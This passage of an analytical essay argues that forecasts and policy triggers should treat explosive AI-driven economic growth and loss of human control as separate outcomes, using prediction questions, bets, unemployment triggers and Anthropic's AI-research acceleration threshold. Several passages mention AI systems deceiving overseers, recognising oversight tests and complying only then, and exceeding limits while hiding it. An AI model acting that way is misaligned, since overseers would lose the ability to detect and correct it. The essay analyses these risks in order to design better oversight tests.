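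A more useful pair might be an inflation-linked bond and a claim on companies' dividends in the same year. Extinction would make both worthless, whereas a boom would probably raise the dividends and leave the bond's payment unchanged. The ratio of their prices should therefore respond to hopes of growth but not to fear of extinction. Changes in how much risk investors will accept would still make the ratio harder to interpret, and few dividend claims extend decades ahead.

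No comparison of this kind can separate doom from bliss in the extreme form that the model uses, because nobody will pay more for an asset that pays out in one case if money is worthless in both. Less extreme booms are easier to detect. Chow and colleagues note that land could become extremely valuable if AI can replace workers but not land, while the prospect of extinction would make it less valuable. But higher interest rates also reduce land prices, so a fall would not necessarily mean that investors expect extinction. Share prices are hard to interpret for the same reason.

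Investment plans give better evidence about growth, because a company that expected extinction would have no commercial reason to build more data centres. Wachter and Wachter (2026) report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 are about twice that. They argue that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. The spending implies high expectations of economic growth, though with great uncertainty. It mostly reflects the beliefs of a few companies' managers, who may be wrong about both growth and danger.

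### Three faulty inferences

Merging the two outcomes also encourages people to draw conclusions about one from evidence about the other. A common mistake is to infer from ordinary growth that AI is not dangerous. In the invented example, learning that there will be no explosive growth reduces the chance of losing control only from 6.7 to 5.4 percent.

The inference would be much stronger for someone who thinks, as Christiano does, that growth will probably accelerate first. Suppose a boom comes first in 95 percent of the worlds where people lose control, with the overall probabilities unchanged. If there is no boom, the chance of losing control then falls to about 0.4 percent. But ordinary growth this year would be reassuring only about the near future. The boom would also have to begin early enough for statisticians to measure it and for governments to respond.

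The opposite mistake is to treat a boom as a sign that people are losing control. In the example, a boom raises the probability of losing control, but only because it is evidence of rapid AI progress. Growth can also speed up for reasons that have little to do with control, such as an oil discovery or, to a lesser degree, the narrow, specialised systems in RAND's Tool World.

An economic boom is a warning if it happens because people are giving up control. For example, if companies grew faster mainly by removing human approval from important decisions, output and danger would rise together. A boom would also be informative if AI companies kept their progress secret, since outsiders might have no better evidence of how capable the systems had become. In either case, investigators would learn more by finding out which decisions people could still reverse than by measuring growth more precisely.

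People also wrongly assume that anyone who doubts explosive growth must doubt the danger too. The two doubts do often go together. Chow and colleagues observe that most economists are less inclined than AI researchers to expect transformative AI soon, less optimistic about growth, and less worried about extinction. But Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic people about risk, expects ordinary growth until AI kills everyone.

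It depends on the reason for the doubt. The next table changes one assumption of the invented example at a time.

| Change to the example | Explosive growth | Loss of control | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7% | 6.7% | 14.6% |
| Rapid AI progress is half as likely | 5.4% | 3.9% | 8.3% |
| A law keeps AI out of most industries | 3.7% | 6.7% | 9.8% |
| Better safeguards halve the danger from rapid progress | 9.7% | 3.7% | 12.5% |

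Someone who doubts that AI will become very capable should lower their estimates of both explosive growth and loss of control, because both depend on very capable AI. Someone who expects regulation, slow construction or weak demand to hold back growth should lower the growth estimate, but that doesn't give them a reason to worry less about control. Moll and Imas argue against double-digit growth mostly in this second way, since they accept that AI capabilities are already exploding. Both kinds of doubt lower the probability of "either", so a forecaster who saw only that number could not tell whether loss of control had become less likely.

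### When one label is enough

There is a reasonable case for merging the two targets. Chow and colleagues use Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI because it is inclusive and covers technology that changes the world without matching every human ability. If the only question is whether something enormous is coming, there is no need to settle first what it will be. A grant-maker deciding whether to study AI at all, or a government deciding whether to hire its first experts, might make the same choice whether it expected explosive growth or loss of control.

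Bond traders similarly need to forecast real interest rates but can ignore why they change. If Chow and colleagues' theory is right and investors are underestimating AI, a trader who bets that real rates will rise should profit whether other investors become hopeful or frightened about AI, as long as the trader collects the money before any extinction.

A merged forecast is also most useful when it is low. If the chance of at least one outcome is 1 percent, neither can be more likely than that. If it is 60 percent, loss of control could have any probability from 0 to 60 percent. A merged forecast can therefore help show that AI deserves little attention, but it becomes less useful as AI seems to deserve more.

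A merged forecast is no longer enough when the right response depends on which outcome is coming. A finance ministry that saw a forecast of 14.6 percent could sensibly set up a small AI office. But the figure would not help it decide whether to hire economists to plan for a collapse in wage tax revenue, or engineers to check that people could still switch off the AI running the power grid.

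## Writing prediction questions that keep the two apart

There are many public forecasts of explosive growth but very few of loss of human control. Most of these forecasts come from sites such as Metaculus, which publish participants' median answer. A question there "resolves" when an administrator settles the answer by applying the question's written criteria.

### Growth questions on Metaculus

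The best-known question, Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020), covers the 15 years after human-level AI. Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* covers the gap between AGI and the first year in which output is 25 percent above every earlier year. These and three related forecasts are:

| Event | Median forecast | Date of forecast |
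|---|---|---|
| World output grows 30% in any of the 15 years after human-level AI | 58% chance | October 2025 |
| World output first exceeds 130% of its past peak | October 2059 | February 2026 |
| World output is first 25% above its past peak | 3.35 years after AGI | July 2026 |
| Fastest world growth in any year this century | 11.3% | June 2026 |
| World growth five years after AGI | 7.4% a year | October 2026 |

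All five concern output alone, so none is a merged target, but they are hard to reconcile. The October 2059 date, from Longterm Wiki's copy of the site, means that forecasters see an even chance of a year of 30 percent growth by then, while the 11.3 percent figure, from Metaculus' *What will the world real GDP growth rate be in 2030*, means that they see less than an even chance of one by 2100.

A second pair of questions, both about exactly the same event, shows that clear wording doesn't guarantee a careful forecast. In October 2025 forecasters gave a 25 percent chance that output would exceed 130 percent of its past peak by December 2035. The next month, Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* (2024) implied only a 15 percent chance by the start of 2043, although a later deadline can't make an event less likely. The first question had 114 forecasters and the second had 43, and some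 forecasters may not have updated their answers for years.

The last row of the table comes from Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024), a series that tells forecasters to assume AGI has not caused human extinction unless a question states otherwise. They are therefore forecasting growth in worlds where people survive, whether or not people are still in control.

### Questions that stand in for control

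Most questions about loss of control use extinction as a proxy. In October 2026, the Metaculus forecast that humans will be extinct five years after AGI was 1 percent. That question would resolve "no" even if people were living comfortably but could no longer change anything.

The Metaculus question *Will there be a positive transition to a world* (2020), about AI far smarter than people, is much broader, because a "positive" transition could require survival, wealth, freedom or all three. The forecast stood at 50 percent in October 2025. The question is due to resolve in 2300, so its 451 forecasters are unlikely to learn the outcome.

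Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass* (2024) splits the future into five outcomes suggested by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and a colleague. In February 2025 forecasters gave 12 percent to AI fizzling out, 27 percent to powerful AI that mostly helps people, 23 percent to powerful AI that mostly harms them, 20 percent to benevolent superintelligence, and 18 percent to superintelligence that destroys humanity. Five outcomes are better than one label, but they are sorted by how capable AI becomes and how well things go. A benevolent superintelligence might not take orders from anyone, so we can't tell from the 20 percent whether forecasters expect humans to stay in control.

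Manifold, a site where people trade on questions with play money, comes closer with *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, which stood at 25 percent in May 2026. The incident must cause more than $100 million in damage during the year, but it can involve an AI system that merely operates in ways its developers did not intend. A faulty trading program could therefore resolve the question as yes. A system that nobody could ever switch off would not count if it did no damage.

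Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment* reproduces a question from a Forecasting Research Institute study and stood at 34 percent in March 2025. It resolves yes if any of five events occurs. In one, AI systems keep at least 5 percent of voting-age citizens out of a national election in a liberal democracy. In another, they restrict the movement of more than 3 percent of a country's residents for three months. An advantage of the question is that journalists could check whether these events had happened. But a government that used obedient AI to enforce its own travel ban could meet the second condition, and the rich population that cannot change course might meet none of the five.

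### The August 2026 bet, clause by clause

The bet between Moll, MacAskill and their partners is worded much more precisely. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 on fast growth in US output per person by the end of 2033, and Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against it. At those odds, the growth side breaks even on average if its chance of winning is 20 percent. That figure is a dividing line between the two sides and not anyone's estimate, since MacAskill might believe the chance is 25 percent or 60 percent.

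The growth side wins only if real GDP per person in some quarter is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. A rebound from a recession would therefore not count.

The most revealing clause is about population. Only human beings count, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. Otherwise, adding as many AI systems as there are Americans would halve output per person and could hide a boom. But the measure still depends on how many people are alive. If output held steady while the population fell by *f*, output per person would be multiplied by 1 / (1 − *f*). This reaches 1.15 when

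*f* = 1 − 1/1.15 = 13.0 percent

If about 45 million Americans died within a year and automated production kept total output steady, the growth side would win because output per person would rise 15 percent. It would also win if output fell 8 percent and the population fell 20 percent, since 0.92 / 0.80 = 1.15. The parties surely did not intend this, and today such a disaster would wreck production too, but this outcome becomes more plausible as the economy needs fewer workers. Betting on total output instead would remove the problem and otherwise hardly change the odds, since the US population grows slowly.

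The settlement rules are good. The parties use one series from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the agency that compiles US GDP, and the bet pays out as soon as a release shows a qualifying quarter. If the figure is between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, they wait for the agency's third estimate. Later revisions do not change the result. Early payment matters because a boom might precede a disaster. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, growth soars in 2028 and most people die in mid-2030, so the side betting on growth could collect before the deaths.

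The bettors trust each other to pay, and no third party holds the money. The amounts rise with consumer prices, which preserves what the winnings can buy, but the winners may still value them less. Suppose the growth side would be twice as rich after a boom and would value each extra dollar half as much. Its break-even probability would then be one-third, because 1/3 × $4 × 0.5 equals 2/3 × $1. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or other existential risks, and that money might also do less good after a boom.

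Two earlier bets dealt with this differently. In *Explosive Growth Bet*, Caplan agreed with the forecaster Matthew Barnett to settle in units of a stock-market index, because $2,000 would be trivial in 2043 if Barnett turned out to be right. Unlike Caplan's bet, Barnett's bet with Ted Sanders had the weakness of counting a jump in energy use alone as explosive growth, since Barnett could win through a 30 percent jump in either world output or energy use.

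*My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, by the economist Bryan Caplan, describes a bet on a merged target. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, by the end of 2044, world output has reached at least four times its 2024 level or fallen to half of it or less. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky wanted to bet that AI would change the economy dramatically without having to decide whether the change would be good.

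Quadrupling in 20 years takes growth of only 7.2 percent a year, so Karnofsky could win without explosive growth. If people permanently lost control while output grew 3 percent a year, output would be 1.8 times its 2024 level and Caplan would win. The bet still has one clause worth copying, in which Caplan, who judges the bet himself, promises to count what AI systems produce for their own purposes, even if official statistics leave it out.

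### Why prices understate disasters

Even a well-written question can have a misleading price if the winners might be unable to collect. Suppose explosive growth has a 10 percent chance, and in half of those cases nobody can collect on a bet because people are dead or contracts are no longer honored. Suppose there is also a 5 percent chance that explosive growth doesn't happen and nobody can collect.

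| | Explosive growth | No explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| **Winners can collect** | 5% | 85% |
| **Nobody can collect** | 5% | 5% |

A contract pays $1 if growth is explosive. A trader who cares only about money will ignore the bottom row, since gains and losses there are equally worthless. The trader breaks even at

price = 5 / (5 + 85) = 5.6 percent

The market would be working perfectly and would still show little more than half of the true probability.

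The price could also move while the probability of explosive growth stayed at 10 percent. If better safeguards let winners collect in nine-tenths of the worlds with explosive growth, the price would rise to 9 / (9 + 85), or 9.6 percent. A question about growth alone can therefore behave like a merged target when people bet money on it.

The bias is worse for loss of control. If loss of control had a 10 percent chance and traders couldn't collect their winnings in nine-tenths of those cases, the price would be 1 / (1 + 90), or 1.1 percent. A commenter on Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets*, a list of Manifold questions about extinction, noted that traders can't profit from being right on many of them, so the prices are polls weighted by play money.

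Scoring with points has the same defect. A forecaster who gives extinction a 1 percent chance will outscore one who gives it 18 percent whenever anyone survives to score them. This is a reason to distrust the 1 percent on Metaculus, but it doesn't show that the true figure is higher. Many people answer honestly even with nothing at stake.

### Who would report it

A question about permanent loss of control is harder to resolve than one about economic growth, because someone has to be able to declare the outcome. Statisticians can publish a growth figure after a boom, and the forecasters who were wrong can check it. But the people affected by a permanent loss of control may be dead, dependent on the systems they would have to report, or unaware that anything has happened. People who can still investigate freely, publish the result and act on it have kept some control.

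If an AI system had deceived its overseers, they would sincerely report that all was well, so a question about loss of control is more likely to resolve to a false "no" than a false "yes". Several remedies each fix a different part of this problem.

Forecasters can ask about events that would come before a loss of control. Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* resolves yes only if a developer tries to disable a system that cost at least $5 million to develop, after it has shown power-seeking behaviour such as taking over a bank account or a large amount of computing power. People would still be around to settle this question. A yes would be ambiguous evidence, though, because it would show that a system had sought power but also that its developer was willing to act against it.

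Forecasters may also learn little about the final outcome from early events. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* compared people worried about AI with sceptics. The median pair's estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe differed by 22.7 percentage points. Learning the answer to one of the best questions resolving by 2030 was expected to narrow that gap by only about 1.2 points. Direct tests of whether people can override a system would probably be more useful than counts of incidents, because the tests measure the ability that people would be losing.

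### Judging by vote

When no statistic exists to resolve a question, a panel can decide the outcome. *Long list of AI questions* uses a "resolution council", a group that agrees to make the subjective judgement, in many of its questions. The Forecasting Research Institute already uses votes in its expert panel. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it asked for the chance that more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert forecast was 80 percent, and the median date, assuming it happens, was 2050.

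An earlier question from the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each as the best match for the world at the end of 2030. The average expert answered 23 percent for rapid progress. The institute first reported this as a 23 percent chance of the rapid scenario, which confused a predicted share of votes with a probability, as titotal argued in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

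A panelist who expects "rapid" to get 23 percent of the vote on average could put the chance of a majority for "rapid" anywhere from zero to just under 46 percent. The chance is zero if the panelist is certain that exactly 23 percent will vote for "rapid". It is 23 percent if the panelist sees a 23 percent chance that everyone will vote for "rapid" and otherwise expects no such votes. It is just under 46 percent if the panelist expects either a bare majority for "rapid" or no votes for it.

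Critics also pointed out that the best match among three descriptions may still be a poor one. The institute accepted both points, and *Introducing LEAP* now reports that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The AGI question avoids the main error because forecasters give the probability of passing a set threshold.

Careful wording cannot help if the panel that resolves the question is compromised. Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100* is due to resolve by a poll of experts in 2100 on how likely an AI catastrophe before 2075 should have seemed in 2023. Only survivors can vote, and a commenter predicted enormous hindsight bias. A panel judging loss of control should vote every year, while its members can still compare their judgement with the test results.

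### Conditional questions and payment in advance

In a conditional question, forecasters estimate how likely one event is if another happens. In a market, traders get their money back if the condition fails. Conditional questions would let a forecaster say that loss of control is likely after AGI without predicting when AGI will arrive. They would also show how closely a forecaster links growth to loss of control, though not whether one causes the other. They don't reduce payment bias, because traders still ignore any outcome in which the condition holds but they couldn't collect their winnings.

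Paying the pessimist in advance does address that bias, because the pessimist can enjoy the money before the disaster. In January 2017, Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030 (Caplan, 2017).

But the bet is also a loan, as the economist Scott Sumner observed in the comments. Doubling money in 13 years is a real return of 5.5 percent a year, and Caplan saw the deal mainly as a bet that interest rates would stay below that. If a safe investment earned 2 percent above inflation, $100 would grow to $129 in that time, so Caplan would break even with a 65 percent chance of being repaid $200. The terms therefore suggest only that Caplan put the chance of not being repaid, for any reason, below about 35 percent. Yudkowsky added that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong belief, and that he wanted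 to exploit Caplan's habit of winning bets.

*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a larger bet with the same problem. Vasco Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Greg Colbourn supports. Colbourn promised €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if he or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. That is a real interest rate of about 21 percent a year. Commenters objected that an ordinary loan would be cheaper and that nobody would have to repay it after extinction either. Colbourn replied that banks would not lend to him without a stable income, and that he wanted to show he was serious.

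Securing repayment was difficult too. Colbourn had heard that a contract using his house as collateral would probably be unenforceable. Setting aside the €20,000 repayment at the start would protect the other party, but someone who could do that would have little need for a €10,000 advance.

Neither bet covers loss of control. Under Caplan's terms, he wins if biological humans are still running around on the Earth's surface, whoever is in charge. A better contract would make repayment due only if an independent panel certified that people could still override certain AI systems. The pessimist would then owe nothing if the panel issued no certificate, which is the right default because the disaster could stop the panel from reporting. But the pessimist would also win undeservedly if the panel ran out of money, so someone would have to fund it in advance.

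### A model set of questions

The questions below combine these remedies. They start with a shared capability milestone because the term "AGI" alone is too loose. Forecasters on Metaculus expect the first general AI in November 2030, two decades before the panel's median date, and much of the difference may come from how demanding the definitions are.

1. **Milestone.** By the end of 2050, will an AI system exist that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour?
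2. **Growth.** If so, will world output in some calendar year exceed 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year, by the end of the tenth year after the milestone?
3. **Control.** If so, will there be 12 consecutive months, by the same deadline, in which no human authority can change or stop the AI systems running an essential function in the United States, China or the European Union?

The milestone is the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI without the requirement that the system be commercially available, because that requirement would exclude AI that a government kept for itself. A standing panel would decide by majority vote whether the milestone had been reached. If it had not been reached by the deadline, the other questions would be void.

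Growth or loss of control counts from the day the questions open, even if it comes before the milestone. In February 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a one-in-four chance that 25 percent growth would come at least 1.2 years before AGI.

The growth question uses total output rather than output per person, so deaths can't raise the figure. It is resolved using the IMF's inflation-adjusted world growth rate, as it stands 12 months after the year ends. Manifold's *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%* accepts figures from any highly credible institution, so a single outlier could settle it. Output counts no matter who ordered it or uses it. If the IMF stopped publishing the rate, or left out large amounts of AI production, the panel would make its own estimate.

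For the control question, the essential functions are electricity, payments, military command and the training of new AI. People have kept control of a function if an order takes effect within 90 days without cutting off food, power or medical care. The panel chooses the orders, tests them every year without notice and publishes the results. A "yes" needs a two-thirds vote. If the panel can't test or publish freely for two years, the answer is "unknown". The question lists specific places because, if it selected countries by their share of world output, growth could change which ones it covered.

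Each forecaster would also estimate the chance of losing control given explosive growth, and of explosive growth given loss of control. Suppose that, given the milestone, someone puts growth at 30 percent, loss of control at 20 percent, and loss of control given growth at 30 percent. The chance of both is 30 percent of 30 percent, or 9 percent, and the rest of the table follows:

| Given the milestone | People lose control | People keep control | Total |
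|---|---|---|---|
| **Explosive growth** | 9% | 21% | 30% |
| **No explosive growth** | 11% | 59% | 70% |
| **Total** | 20% | 80% | 100% |

The probability of explosive growth given loss of control must then be 9/20, or 45 percent. A forecaster who answered 60 percent would contradict the earlier answers and have to revise one of them.

Applied to the four possible outcomes, the criteria give these results:

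| Outcome | Explosive growth? | Control lost? |
|---|---|---|
| AI spreads through offices, output grows 3% a year, and people can withdraw the systems | No | No |
| An expensive AI has a decisive hold over a government while the economy carries on as before | No | Yes, if the tests reveal it |
| Output doubles every year or two within limits that governments can enforce | Yes | No, if services survive the tests |
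| Output doubles every year or two and nobody can stop or redirect the AI | Yes | Yes, or unknown |

The third outcome is stricter than it looks, because under Plan A governments would fail the tests if their only way to stop the AI was to destroy the data centres the economy depended on.

The second outcome is the hardest to classify. An AI system that has persuaded officials to trust it has no reason to disobey them, and it might recognise a test order and comply. Having outsiders choose the tests makes this less likely, but armies will resist letting them test military command. The criteria are therefore most likely to miss a loss of control when the economy looks ordinary.

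Forecasters should give "unknown" its own probability instead of counting it as "no". If they put "yes" at 8 percent and "unknown" at 7 percent, a reader can see that the chance of losing control might be as high as 15 percent even if every "no" is correct.

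## Setting policy triggers for each outcome

Forecasters can wait 12 months to resolve a question about loss of control, but a government may have to act sooner. It can prepare by setting a trigger, a measurable condition that puts a previously agreed policy into effect. In the United States, for example, unemployed people can already draw benefits for longer when unemployment in their state is high enough. A trigger saves time in a crisis, and people can agree to it before they know who will bear the burden. But a condition that works well for triggering economic support can be nearly useless for triggering safety measures.

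### Three kinds of trigger

Economic triggers use results such as growth, unemployment or profits. They detect AI that people already use widely, and they are slow. Suppose US growth jumped from 3 to 30 percent a year on 1 January. The fourth quarter would be the first in which output was more than 20 percent above its level a year earlier. The Bureau of Economic Analysis would publish that figure at the end of the following January, almost 13 months after the boom began. Unemployment figures come out every month, but they too describe what has already happened.

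Capability triggers are based on what a model can do or how much computing power its training uses. A company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, so a rule based on computing power can apply before the model exists. Testing a model's abilities requires a model that is at least partly trained, but it can still happen before anyone uses the model.

However, capability triggers show only what might happen. Those based on computation also need regular updating. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given model by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^25 operations today would take about 10^24 in two years and fall below a fixed limit. Testing abilities directly avoids this problem, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting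 harder to measure.

Control triggers use evidence about whether people can still direct AI, such as incidents and failed tests of oversight. This is the most direct evidence of danger, but an incident can set off a trigger only if somebody notices and reports it. For example, Australia's government learned of the June 2026 breach of its Medicare portal three months later.

The number of recorded incidents can fall even as the danger rises. Suppose AI agents exceed their limits 20 times in one year and overseers notice 18. The next year, more capable agents do so 60 times but hide it well, and overseers notice only 12.

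Tests of oversight can give earlier warning because people can run them before anything goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how well people can oversee and intervene in what the company's AI agents do, how much AI research AI performs, and how the company divides its computing power. The oversight measure could support a control trigger, while the other two are closer to capability triggers.

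### Ireland's 26 percent

Even a slow trigger can give a false alarm. In July 2016 Ireland's Central Statistics Office reported that GDP had grown 26.3 percent in 2015, having earlier estimated 7.8 percent. The figure was so high mainly because a few multinational companies had moved assets, especially intellectual property, to Ireland. Income from those assets then counted as Irish output, even when factories in other countries made the products.

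The figure would have exceeded Cotra's 20 percent threshold, though Irish household incomes had risen by far less than 26 percent. The office now also publishes a modified measure of national income that removes much of the distortion.

AI could cause the same problem on a larger scale, because a trained model is also intellectual property that a company can move to another country on paper. World output is less vulnerable, since transfers between countries should largely cancel out. A national growth trigger would be safer if it also required a sharp rise in something companies can't move on paper, such as real household consumption.

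### The cost of a mismatch

Tying a policy to the wrong outcome is a bigger problem than false alarms in the data. In the invented example, growth is explosive in 970 of 10,000 worlds and people lose control in 670. Both happen in 181 worlds, so a government that adopts emergency safety measures only when growth is explosive would not adopt them in 489 of the 670 worlds where people lose control. The table compares this trigger with one based on rapid AI progress, which occurs in 3,000 worlds.

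| Safety measures start when | Alarms | Losses of control covered | Losses of control missed | Alarms where people keep control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth is explosive | 970 | 181 | 73% | 81% |
| AI progress is rapid | 3,000 | 600 | 10% | 80% |

About the same share of alarms are unnecessary whether the trigger is rapid progress or growth, but the rapid-progress trigger covers more than three times as many losses of control. It also goes off three times as often, and the measures cost money each time. If the measures prevent half of the losses they cover, the extra 2,030 alarms prevent about 210 more losses, or one for every ten alarms. The broader trigger is worth having if the harm from a loss of control is at least ten times the cost of one set of measures. A permanent loss seems to meet that condition easily.

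The table's figures for the growth trigger are too favorable because they include alarms that would come too late. If people lose control before the boom in half of the 181 worlds with both outcomes, the measures would be early enough for only 14 percent of all losses of control. The 13 months needed to measure a boom would reduce that share further. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, people probably lose their last chance to keep control in December 2027, so growth figures for 2028 would come too late.

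Starting income support only when people lose control of AI would work just as badly. It would miss 81 percent of economic booms, and in 73 percent of the cases where it started, there would be no boom.

A government might try to avoid both mistakes by starting every measure when *either* outcome occurs, perhaps by declaring that transformative AI has arrived. This rule would trigger 1,459 times. The country would need a response only to explosive growth in 54 percent of those cases, only to loss of control in 34 percent, and to both in 12 percent. Some of the measures would therefore be unnecessary in 88 percent of cases.

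Delay also matters much more for safety measures than for economic support. A family whose benefits arrive three months late can receive back payments, although it may have lost its home by then, but nothing similar can make up for a permanent loss of human control over AI. Economic support can therefore wait for economic results, at least for a while, but most safety measures have to start while the danger is still only a possibility.

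### Support that follows unemployment

Anthropic treats the two problems separately in its proposals. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* introduces one framework for catastrophic risks from the most powerful models and another for workers and the economy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also lists losing control of AI systems and serious economic disruption as distinct risks in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026).

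In the economic framework, published in June, Anthropic (2026) uses unemployment as the main trigger:

| US unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts that would eventually cover all working-age adults, wage insurance, training grants, and tax credits for firms that adopt AI but keep their workers and move them into different roles |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, payments to people whose benefits have run out, and rules that slow the displacement of workers |
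| Above historical peaks | Long-term income replacement, perhaps paid for by new taxes on capital, consumption or AI use |

Growth is not a trigger at any level, because a boom that kept everyone employed at good wages would not require longer unemployment benefits. Anthropic argues that if growth and unemployment rise together, high unemployment is the strongest sign that much of society is missing out.

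Another advantage of unemployment as a trigger is that nobody has to prove AI caused it. A laid-off accountant needs money whether AI or an ordinary recession caused the layoff. Longer benefits were useful in 2009, when US unemployment reached 10 percent for reasons unrelated to AI. But the second level's rules on displacement need evidence about the cause, because slowing firms' use of AI would do little good in a recession that began with a banking crisis.

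The top level might start too late. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, growth is above 15 percent and unemployment is 11.9 percent, well below the US rates of 14.8 percent in April 2020 and roughly 25 percent in 1933. The country would still be at the second level during one of the fastest booms in history. Many people might also keep their jobs on lower pay or stop looking for work, and neither group counts as unemployed. Anthropic therefore recommends also watching wages, labour force participation and labour's share of national income.

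The US program for extending unemployment benefits shows how the details of a trigger can defeat its purpose. Anthropic notes that the program's triggers can take effect late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. The standard trigger requires the share of insured workers claiming benefits to average at least 5 percent over 13 weeks, and that average must be at least 120 percent of the average for the same weeks in the previous two years.

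This suits a recession, but it would work badly if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. Suppose the rate jumped from 2 to 8 percent and stayed there. In the second year, the average for the previous two would be 5 percent, so the threshold would be 6 percent and the longer benefits would continue. In the third year, the average would be 8 percent and the threshold 9.6 percent, so the longer benefits would stop even though just as many people were out of work. States can adopt alternative triggers, but Anthropic wants the extension to be automatic and the same everywhere.

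Some economic measures have to start before any trigger is met. The investment accounts belong to the lowest level because they need years to grow. At a return of 7 percent a year, money takes about ten years to double, so money invested a month before someone loses a job will have barely grown.

OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, the company's summary of a paper it released in April 2026, includes a similar plan. Cash, training and wage insurance would expand automatically once "AI-driven disruption exceeds defined thresholds". Governments would still have to define the thresholds, and "AI-driven" could be hard to establish because employers have reasons to exaggerate or hide AI's role in layoffs. Anthropic's proposed trigger, the unemployment rate, is easier to apply. OpenAI also separates economic support from safety. Its proposals for audits, incident reporting and plans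 to contain dangerous models are in a different part of the list, and none depends on the state of the economy.

### Safety rules that begin with training

The safety rules in Anthropic's other framework would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer would also have to earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. These companies would have to test their models, publish the results, hire independent evaluators and maintain strong security. The government could block or deter the release of models that posed a significant risk of catastrophe.

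The conditions about money concern the developer's finances, not the country's economy. They exempt small companies without making safety depend on an economic boom. The spending condition is particularly useful because the rules would still apply to a large company that kept its AI in-house and sold nothing.

The power to block releases would not be enough to prevent loss of control, because a company can give a model a great deal of authority over the company's own computers before releasing it. In November 2026 Amodei proposed that governments should also be able to block training and internal use. Lifland (2026) supports this in the AI Futures Project's response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, but expects bitter disputes about individual decisions because the science of assessing risk is so immature.

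Anthropic has few proposals for what to do once a system has escaped its developer's control, and says this part of its plan needs much more work. Its ideas so far include better detection and infrastructure for shutting such systems down. The economic framework is more detailed, probably because governments have dealt with unemployment for a long time but have almost no experience with uncontrolled AI.

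### A threshold Anthropic has already met

The best recent test of a capability trigger concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that AI able to build its own successor without people might increase the risk of losing control, because any failure to secure, monitor or shape one system would matter more for the next.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for the automation of AI research. A company meets it if one of its models could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI helps double the pace of progress, so that models improve as much in one year as they would have in two. More staff or computing power could also double the pace, so in the second case automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

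On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced in a document for investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces how the company's position changed:

- **August:** Anthropic's risk report estimated that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two.
- **26 October:** The company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
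- **2 November:** It added that this had already occurred in the past.
- **10 November:** It declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, and not on what it had observed in current ones.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluator METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated from the unredacted report that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, according to Zinner, though most relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

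If the threshold was crossed in mid-July, the declaration came nearly four months late. A growth trigger would be slower, but that delay is still long enough for a company to train another model.

The number is also very uncertain. METR's later assessment put Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. A threshold of 2 can't separate safe from dangerous when the plausible range is this wide. It would be better to start some precautions at a central estimate of 1.5 and stronger ones at 2, so that the policy depends less on a single disputed figure.

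Letting expectations count is a sensible way to make the trigger earlier, because benchmark results describe research that has already happened. But it also makes the decision harder for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, which the company said was to avoid helping other developers. The redacted material included forecasts for future models, so the public knows Anthropic's decision but can't assess the main reason for it.

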